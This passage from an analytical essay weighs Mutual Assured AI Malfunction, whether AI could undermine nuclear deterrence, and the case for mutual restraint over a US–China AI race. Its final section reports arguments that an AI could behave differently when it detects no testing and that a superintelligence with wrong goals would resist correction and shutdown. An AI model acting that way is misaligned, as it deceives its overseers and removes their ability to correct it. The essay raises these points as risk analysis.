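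Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War balance, which depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, by making a first strike the normal response. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the difference and compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also want MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. But Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is little help in predicting what the United States and China would do to each other.

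### The chain of premises

For MAIM to hold back the leading state, several things have to happen in sequence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets them out for a case in which the United States leads in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) and China might sabotage its work.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
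|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI development and delays it by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

China has good reasons to watch American AI closely, and Delaney thinks that if recursive self-improvement took months or years, China would have time to notice it. But influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might be looking in the wrong place. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. When he wrote, most reports suggested that Chinese experts also saw the competition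 as gradual. China might also trust its nuclear weapons to protect it, whatever the United States built.

Even a frightened China might not attack. It would have to weigh the risk of American retaliation, and it might expect to keep up by stealing models. Missile strikes on a rival's civilian computing are far outside what states now consider acceptable, although cyberattacks are common. Distrust makes an attack more likely, because an American promise not to overthrow the Communist Party would be hard to enforce once the United States had the power to do it. Delaney considers whether American developers could train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without the same safeguard. He suspects Washington would be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

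Whether the United States would then back down would depend partly on what China offered. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to commit sabotage would probably accept limits on its own AI too, and that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. But an American president might see backing down as humiliating, or dismiss the threat because many earlier Chinese "final warnings" had little consequence.

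The weakest premise is probably that China would sabotage American AI effectively, even though Delaney gives it the same odds as American retreat. China would have to decide to attack, accept the risk of retaliation and do enough damage to set the United States back six months. This premise also depends on the next one, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Raising all three probabilities to 80% would bring their product to only 51%.

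If the threat worked perfectly, the United States would hold back and China would never have to sabotage anything, so the 25% is not the chance that MAIM works as a deterrent. On Delaney's definitions, a six-month delay requires China's fear and its successful sabotage, but not an American retreat. Those two conditions together have a 42% chance.

### Whether sabotage would do enough

A damaged project can recover. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds that developers track a model's training closely and could return to the last good version if someone tampered with it. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium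 centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed those projects down, though he admits that the sample is small.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a project. Escalating sabotage would demonstrate resolve and force the rival to divert money from research to protection. If the rival fortified its project and refused all talks, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. By Snyder's standard, though, much of this is defence rather than deterrence.

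The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. A six-month setback would erase a six-month lead, which may be enough for the moment for a state that fears domination, but it would achieve much less against a rival two years ahead. With the American lead as short as it was in 2026, China would not need to destroy American AI to draw level. A defender of MAIM made a similar point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, and suggested that stealing a model could itself count as this kind of attack because it narrows the gap. But the leader could recover and pull ahead again, so the saboteur would have to keep attacking.

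Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic problem in a 2025 RAND essay, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its own AI project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival disabled the project, so it might as well carry on. If sabotage leaves a state exactly where holding back would have left it, then C equals S in the earlier inequality and the smallest q that deters is 1, which means that only sabotage certain to work could deter.

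Suppose a rival values success at 100, holding back at −50, and a failed attempt at −75, because failure adds wasted spending and physical damage. Deterring it then requires an 86% chance of disabling its project. If the state making the threat promises to hold back for as long as the rival does, the rival might value holding back at 0, and a 57% chance would be enough. MAIM is therefore much more likely to work if the state making the threat is also restraining itself.

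Abecassis expects states to take the more dangerous route and add threats of punishment. If sabotage can only delay a project, they would have to threaten things the rival values more, including targets unrelated to AI. MAIM begins as deterrence by denial but, under pressure, might turn into deterrence by punishment, which strategists usually consider less stable.

Some critics argue that no such threat could produce a stable equilibrium, a situation that neither side would want to leave on its own. In one version of their argument, each state can develop AI cautiously, race for superintelligence or attack the other's project, and the prize for winning the race is infinite. Racing then beats caution whatever the other side does, because even a tiny chance of an infinite prize outweighs any finite loss. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a real state would pursue superintelligence at all costs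 if it foresaw a strong response.

Treating the prize as infinite assumes that deterrence fails. If governments reasoned that way, nuclear weapons would not deter them either. The objection still has force when the prize is finite but very large, since the required chance of sabotage, q, rises towards 1 as the prize, G, grows. But the risk of losing control of the AI makes deterrence easier. Suppose a state that completes its project has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe that costs it 200. Completing the project is then worth only 10 on average. If holding back costs nothing and sabotage costs 50, a 17% chance of sabotage is enough to deter the state. Leaders who take the risk of catastrophe seriously would be far easier to deter, and some would hold back without any threat.

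### Where the line would be

Abecassis sets seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the defender must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The defender must also be credibly able and credibly willing to carry out its threat. Finally, the threatened loss must exceed the gain, and the target must take losses and gains into account when it decides.

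He thinks MAIM's main weakness is the lack of a workable red line. Hendrycks gives the example of a fleet of AIs doing fully automated research, but by then it may be too late. A government might convert AIs that write ordinary software into AI researchers very quickly, leaving its rivals little time to find out and respond. An earlier line that covered dangerous projects would also cover much ordinary progress, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep improving after training.

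Threatening sabotage to obtain inspections is also circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack when its rival crosses a line if it needs the inspections to know when the line has been crossed. Abecassis thinks the state would have to threaten something else to get inspections, and states have reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have AI systems taking months or years to produce superintelligence once they begin developing better AI systems themselves, which would leave time to act. If the process could be faster, inspections could support red lines set earlier in development. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. The United States has never said exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. Laws also often rely on imprecise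 words like "reasonable".

Some vagueness is clearly tolerable, but these examples have advantages that AI lacks. Courts decide what "reasonable" means in disputed cases, but nobody has that authority over rival superpowers. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down, while a recursion might produce no visible event until it was well advanced. Whether states could detect one is a separate and difficult question.

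The self-improvement that Amodei described in September 2026 fell short of the full automation that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind, but AI did more of the work each month. Without a clear line between the two, a rival determined to stop a recursion would have had trouble deciding when to object.

Abecassis would prefer to draw the lines around making advanced chips and concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay useful AI along with the dangerous kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an agreement of this kind, which would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

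### Would a nuclear power strike another over a data centre?

States sometimes attack because they expect to be weaker later. In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead states to attack for this reason. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. After examining three scenarios, they judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

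Their findings reverse the usual picture of MAIM, in which the state that is behind attacks the one that is ahead. A state that already had AGI might use force to keep its rivals from catching up, and it would probably have better weapons for doing so. On current trends, the United States is the state most likely to face that temptation.

According to the summary by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, RAND's later report on the subject identifies four variables: how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well different preventive strategies would work, what their downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger of war is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be fast and the front-runner's advantage to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder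 of Anthropic, notes the awkward implication that convincing politicians of AI's importance could make war more likely.

Exercises offer some support for this case. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND games in which the participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response. That response would have required cutting short the US government's usual procedures. Such games show how arguments can develop among officials, but the participants don't face the consequences of a real war.

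The nearest historical cases involve nuclear programmes. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson report that an official who had worked for President Kennedy recalled the president being willing to "consider politically dangerous moves" to coerce China, which was then developing a bomb. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first weapon in 1964. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but did not. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

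Data centres have become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But that conflict was already under way, and neither host country had nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia to stop a superintelligence project would be a far graver decision.

Suppose leaders think that domination by a rival would be exactly as bad as nuclear war. A strike then makes sense only if it reduces the chance of domination by more than it increases the chance of nuclear war. If they see a 10% chance that the rival's project will lead to domination, and a strike would halve it, they should accept no more than 5 percentage points of additional nuclear risk. If they see a 90% chance, they could accept up to 45. These numbers are invented, but they show why the beliefs of a few leaders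 matter so much. The same reasoning suggests that covert sabotage is a more believable threat than a missile strike, because it is less likely to lead to war.

Leaders probably don't yet trust any forecast of domination enough to order a missile strike on a nuclear power. Mazarr also writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack might be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think China's leaders might risk American domination rather than attack.

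Even if deliberate war were unlikely, war could still start by mistake. In their 2025 essay, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that each side would watch the other's AI development with near paranoia, because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. Mazarr recalls that they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would at least introduce warnings, talks and intermediate steps.

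The race itself does supply the motive for an attack. But under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments would also prepare for sabotage, treat it as legitimate and leave their own AI projects vulnerable to it, which would make an attack easier to order.

Several RAND researchers propose protecting the data centres instead. The report that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant facilities, so that an attacker gains less from destroying any one of them. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win or slow an AI race.

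*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state relying on MAIM would have only ballistic missiles left to threaten them with, which would be dangerously unstable. If the projects were protected against missiles too, there would be much less temptation to attack them, but rivals could then do little to prevent a bid for dominance.

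### A threat that also restrains democracies

MAIM applies equally to democracies and dictatorships, so the United States and China should each expect the other to sabotage any recursion it attempts. Because American companies were ahead at the end of 2026, they were the most likely to attempt one first, and the scheme would initially have restrained a democracy more than an authoritarian state.

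A democratic government could reasonably accept this, giving up the chance to dominate the world in exchange for a better chance that nobody else would. Mutual restraint would also make the threat work better, as the earlier figures suggest, and it would slow both sides down, leaving more time to make AI safe. But Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up the opportunity to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. That loss is serious for anyone who shares Amodei's hopes for a coalition, but much less so for anyone who doubts that a democracy could be trusted with total dominance.

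Delaney reduces the choice to three broad outcomes: MAIM could escalate into nuclear war, it could lead to a negotiated slowdown and a future that America shares with China, or China might do nothing and leave the United States to race ahead alone. Someone who thinks AI will be very hard to control without a long delay has reason to accept some risk of conflict to get one. If nuclear war seems the greater danger, it may be better to reassure China than to encourage threats in either direction.

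MAIM and the strategy of keeping a lead also call for different levels of security at AI companies. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want much stronger security, partly to stop China from stealing models. Delaney points out that those who prefer MAIM have reason to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it without using missiles. It would be difficult to leave a system open to Chinese sabotage while still preventing theft. Delaney also suggests building data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. That would be easier to combine with good security.

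*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a system of sabotage threats can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and is able to disrupt them. An open society may be at a disadvantage because its companies publish research, announce their data centres and compete for attention. If China could follow American progress while hiding its own, these threats would restrain the democracies and leave China fairly free. Democracies without frontier models might make threats of their own, but few could carry them out.

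These measures would do little for people living under an authoritarian government. MAIM targets projects that might upset the balance between states, and surveillance like that in Xinjiang doesn't require such a project. A government could accept inspections, stay well away from a recursion and still use weaker AI to identify its critics.

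## The case that nuclear and conventional deterrence will hold

Supporters of a coalition lead and supporters of MAIM both fear that a state far ahead in AI could dominate even countries with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner, for instance, thinks superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI says he could be right but that this is uncertain. If he is wrong, coming second in AI would be damaging but survivable, and governments would have far less reason to race or to bomb data centres.

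James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive advances in AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He means the argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence, so it does not depend on AI progress stalling. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also expect deterrence to survive, but they worry more than Fearon does about a sudden jump in AI. They wrote about the problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it in more detail in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

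### What a surviving arsenal does

A state's second-strike capability depends less on how many warheads it owns than on how many would survive a surprise attack and could still receive orders. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers, and Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone. An authoritarian state trying to disarm the main democracies would therefore have the most trouble finding their submarines. To disarm China or Russia, the United States would have to find trucks as well as submarines.

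Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, even though its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny. Before 1945 a state that weak would have needed a powerful ally for protection. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. So even if superb AI let an army win every battle, its government might not dare to send it to a nuclear-armed enemy's capital.

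To escape this vulnerability, a state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, shoot them down afterwards or block the launch order.

### Finding submarines

To disarm a country that has missile submarines, an attacker would have to locate every submarine at sea, track them all and sink them at almost the same time. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic.

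Radar is little use underwater because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. Searchers depend mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with its own noise. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. AI could help searchers by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that tuning signal processing to catch more submarines unavoidably produces more false alarms.

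The side hiding its submarines can jam sensors and use decoys that sound like submarines. China and Russia, whose submarines are easier to detect, keep them close to home in waters they can guard with aircraft, mines and attack submarines. Stefanick expects new sensors to help defenders first, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. He thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

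In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that people most often say will expose submarines. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a serious threat to submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Climate change may even help submarines hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range at which they can be heard in most of the areas studied.

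Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, however, warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that keeping submarines hidden may eventually become impossible. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was already fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. China now has its own undersea surveillance initiative, although Horowitz (2026) cautioned in testimony to a US congressional commission that there is little public information about it.

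### Tracking mobile launchers

Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see than submarines, and AI is well suited to spotting them in large collections of satellite images. But an attacker would need to know where every launcher would be when the attacker's missiles arrived, which is harder than knowing where each had been. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that one company's 21 imaging satellites could photograph a given place about six times a day, and that the company planned to increase this to 30 times a day.

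Thirty evenly spaced satellite passes a day would be 48 minutes apart. In that time a launcher averaging 30 kilometres an hour could move up to 24 kilometres, so it might be anywhere in an area of about 1,800 square kilometres. More satellites would shrink that area, and radar satellites can see through cloud.

The countermeasures are mostly cheap. Crews can drive under netting, hide in tunnels and put decoys on the road, and in a crisis their government could attack the satellites. MacDonald concludes in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how crews operate can keep launchers survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. Experts expect submarines to remain survivable for longer.

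It also assumes that the launchers have left their bases. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has argued in detail that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. He points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so the launchers would be parked in known places if an attack came without warning.

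### Missile defence

According to Pimpale, the United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired each one at a different warhead, it would stop about 24. Russia or China could send hundreds of warheads, mixed with decoys that cost far less than the interceptors fired at them. The defender would have less than half an hour to tell the warheads from the decoys, all travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound.

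AI could help missile defences predict trajectories and recognise decoys, but an adversary can disguise its missile tests so that the software trains on misleading data. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop a North Korean attack but not a Russian one.

Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Most experts think the side launching missiles still has a large advantage over the side defending against them. That could change if a first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the launching side's missiles, because a modest defence might then stop the rest.

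### Warning and command systems

An attacker might try to prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons first. It would have to blind the warning systems or cut every channel that could carry an order, and keep them cut until it had destroyed the weapons or overthrown the government. AI can already find serious software flaws, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent and the hardest to assess.

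The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Nuclear states build backup channels that use different frequencies and software, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Fearon recommends separating nuclear systems from outside networks much more strictly. An intruder also cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear war.

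Silencing a government may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were killed. Such arrangements discourage strikes on a country's leadership but increase the risk of a mistaken launch. Keeping a human in charge of launches is a widely endorsed safeguard, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that nuclear states have not agreed on what this requires.

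### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker must destroy 50 launchers and has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8%. On average, two or three launchers would survive.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 50 launchers | 200 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
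| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Asia Times reports that Chinese articles have claimed a new surveillance system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, note that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines. Even if the claim were true, an attacker facing ten submarines would have a 40% chance of missing at least one.

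This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, however. Launchers share bases, designs, habits and communications, so a single discovery might expose them all. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has made such a discovery, and that its probability of destroying each launcher is 99.9% if it has and 90.1% if it hasn't. The average is still 95%, but the chance of destroying all 50 rises from 8% to about 48%. At the extreme, a method that finds either every launcher or none would destroy all 50 in 95% of cases.

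*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would justify the strike. If π is the chance that the strike succeeds completely and D is the damage from retaliation, then, ignoring the cost of mounting the attack, the prize must be worth at least (1 − π)D/π. This is the earlier condition for deterrence with S, the expected loss from holding back, set to zero. If the chance of complete success is 8%, the prize must be worth about 12 times the damage. At 48% it must be worth slightly more than the damage, and at 95% only about a twentieth of it. A defender with 50 launchers might therefore gain more from making them different from one another than from building another 50 of the same kind.

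A common weakness can also hurt the attacker, since one good decoy or one software fault might save the whole arsenal. The attacker also does not know p. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to be certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and risk the country on that claim.

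Most academic specialists think an attacker would need complete success, because a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. American policy, however, has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing 2 cities is very different from losing 20. In the independent case with 50 launchers, there is a 96% chance that no more than five survive. If each launcher carried one warhead and missile defences stopped nine out of ten, the chance that no warhead got through would rise from 8% to 78%. These defences would help the attacker much less against submarines, because they would let through about 20 warheads from a single surviving submarine carrying 200.

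### Whether defenders could adapt in time

Fearon assumes that a threatened state would respond with countermeasures, but some would take years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, begun in 2020, was due to be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI could become able to disarm its rivals within two to five years. On that timeline, new submarines would arrive too late, but a defender could disperse its launchers, deploy decoys and raise its alert level much sooner.

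In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. He expects AI to be able to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and notes that interceptors costing $100,000 would give the defender the cost advantage. With cheaper hardware, the leading state could also afford huge networks of radar satellites and underwater drones to look for submarines.

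Pimpale's figures do not quite support that conclusion. Cutting the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold reduction would only make it as expensive as the missile. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up about half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale in effect replies that manufacturing and parts would get cheaper too, citing a navigation device that can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. That may be right, but he also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same, which is hard to believe of a country whose AI is only months behind.

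Winter-Levy thinks deterrence depends mainly on whether AI advances faster than states can adapt to it. A dangerous surprise seems most likely to come from an intelligence agency getting much better at interpreting data it already collects, because a rival might not notice the change. It would notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors spread across an ocean. Even if a state's technology changed overnight, he thinks politics and bureaucracy would still slow its preparations for a first strike.

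Even if states adapt successfully, they might do so by building more warheads, driving their launchers faster and letting junior commanders order a launch, all of which make accidents more likely. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. As Rendall and colleagues put it, even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". Such fears raise S in the earlier inequality.

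### Amodei's replies

Amodei grants that the nuclear deterrent may survive powerful AI but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. AI might find a way to detect submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. He wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their arsenals more secure, but adds that nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or which defences would work against it.

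Fearon's countermeasures are a good answer to most of the methods Amodei names, but nobody can give a specific answer to methods that haven't been thought of yet. Fearon likens arguing about such methods to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He says that if AI could do anything physics allows, no defence would help, and racing to build it would make little sense because people could not safely trust even their own government with it.

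He prefers to ask what AI could not do. It could not predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private to choose a line of attack, and it could not hold a trial nuclear war to learn from. These limits leave any attacker with some uncertainty, but they do not show how much. A leader who had seen an AI system give excellent advice for years might also trust it about whether an attack would succeed.

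Much of the disagreement between Fearon and Amodei is about how to act on a risk that both consider uncertain. Fearon thinks a disarming strike is too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preventive attacks, while Amodei thinks the possibility is reason enough to keep democracies ahead. Fearon's case seems stronger against bombing data centres than against withholding chips, because bombing would create an immediate risk of nuclear war to avoid a speculative later loss. On either view, nuclear powers have good reason to make their forces harder to destroy.

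Amodei also replies that a state might conquer others through surveillance and propaganda alone. If a foreign government's AI agents shaped voters' opinions for years, until those voters elected leaders who did what that government wanted, there would be no attack to retaliate against, and the new leaders would control the arsenal.

Hidden submarines don't protect against this. Fearon considers persuasion on that scale fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. He may well be right, but his forecast is about how people respond to propaganda and doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. He still ranks mass subversion among the main dangers of advanced AI. A bitterly divided country might also do badly in a nuclear standoff that tested each side's resolve, even if its submarines were safe.

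Amodei also worries that an aggressor might call a democracy's bluff. It is unclear whether a government would start a nuclear war to stop a drone swarm, even one that might conquer its country. The logic of the auction suggests that the invaded country would accept more nuclear risk than the invader, because it has more at stake. But states sometimes call such bluffs. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones in June 2025 to destroy Russian bombers that could carry them. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The raid did not threaten Russia's survival, so it is better evidence about lesser red lines than about an invasion.

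### Aggression below the nuclear threshold

No government can plausibly threaten nuclear war over stolen files, a power cut or the loss of an uninhabited reef. The more certain both sides are that neither will start a nuclear war, the freer each may feel to use lesser force, a problem strategists call the stability–instability paradox. A state with better AI could exploit that freedom through years of hacking, economic pressure and small territorial gains.

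Winter-Levy describes the record of using sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda to coerce nuclear powers as extremely mixed. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have had little success changing its behaviour on matters it cares about. China would probably find it just as hard to force the United States to give up something vital. Countries without nuclear weapons are more exposed to this kind of coercion.

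They have to rely more on conventional forces, where Fearon expects AI to favor the defender. Better surveillance and targeting hurt whoever has to cross open ground, usually the attacker. If both sides had strong AI, each might also suspect that the other had penetrated its networks, which would make any complicated offensive riskier to start.

But he accepts that the first state to exploit a new weapon can sometimes seize territory, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. He gives the example of China using AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. US bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. As a remedy, he favours spreading conventional missiles among submarines, trucks and bombers, much as nuclear powers do with their nuclear weapons. That takes time, so a lead of a year or two in AI could matter more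 to Taiwan than to the United States.

Nuclear deterrence protects governments that repress their own people, since foreign armies cannot safely overthrow a regime that can destroy their cities. If AI also freed such a regime from fearing its own soldiers, its nuclear arsenal would help make the dictatorship permanent.

Most democracies have no nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel do, while countries such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and Australia depend on an American promise to defend them, which some of them have begun to doubt. Submarines that no enemy can find make it possible for America to keep that promise, but they do not remove the doubt Schelling heard from Frenchmen about whether it would. British and French weapons complicate an aggressor's calculations in Europe, although Pimpale thinks it very unclear whether either country would use them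 against China on America's behalf. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and no treaty commits another country to defend it.

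## The case for mutual restraint instead of a race

Supporters of mutual restraint think that a state seeking a decisive lead to deter its rivals makes everyone less safe, including itself. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark wrote that the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He called the contest for human-level AI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, because he expects companies to build such AI before anyone knows how to control it. Amodei's entente would bring that moment closer by "scaling quickly".

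Amodei accepts that people could lose control of advanced AI, but he is more hopeful than Tegmark about preventing it. They may also disagree about the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. A reader commented under Tegmark's essay that the main question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than that. The reader put Amodei's estimate of doom at 5–25%, and guessed that he saw a 50–75% chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody intervened. Someone who held both estimates would have a reason to race, but would lose that reason if the estimates were reversed.

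Tegmark proposes that countries keep developing "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, but hold back general AI until its developers can show that it is safe. Governments would set standards for AI as they do for medicines and aircraft. A developer would have to quantify the risk of losing control, much as jet engine makers have to quantify failure rates. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

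The plan's main attraction is that it needs little trust at the start. But it relies on his view that general AI would, for now, add little to what tools can do. A government that expected general AI to transform its armed forces would have a strong reason to loosen its own standards.

### Three risks of a race

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues identify three risks: a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could trigger a war, and humans could lose control of the AI.

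At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. Spies could steal the results of American work. A race would also give China more reason to invest, and if China is not already racing, an American push for superintelligence could lead it to start.

The danger of war goes beyond the preventive attacks that MAIM's critics fear. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already hacked its forces. Racing would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch its weapons.

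Loss of control is the risk that Rendall and colleagues consider new, and potentially the worst. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but a system can behave well for many reasons, and it might act differently outside training or when it can tell that nobody is testing it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction even if it bore humans no ill will. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

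*Against racing to AGI* disputes the claim that racing helps with this problem because researchers need advanced models to study. It argues that if racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation of AI lasts half as long before the next replaces it. Researchers then have half as long to study it, or to use it for safety work, before they face something more dangerous. Tests also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when it finds a problem.

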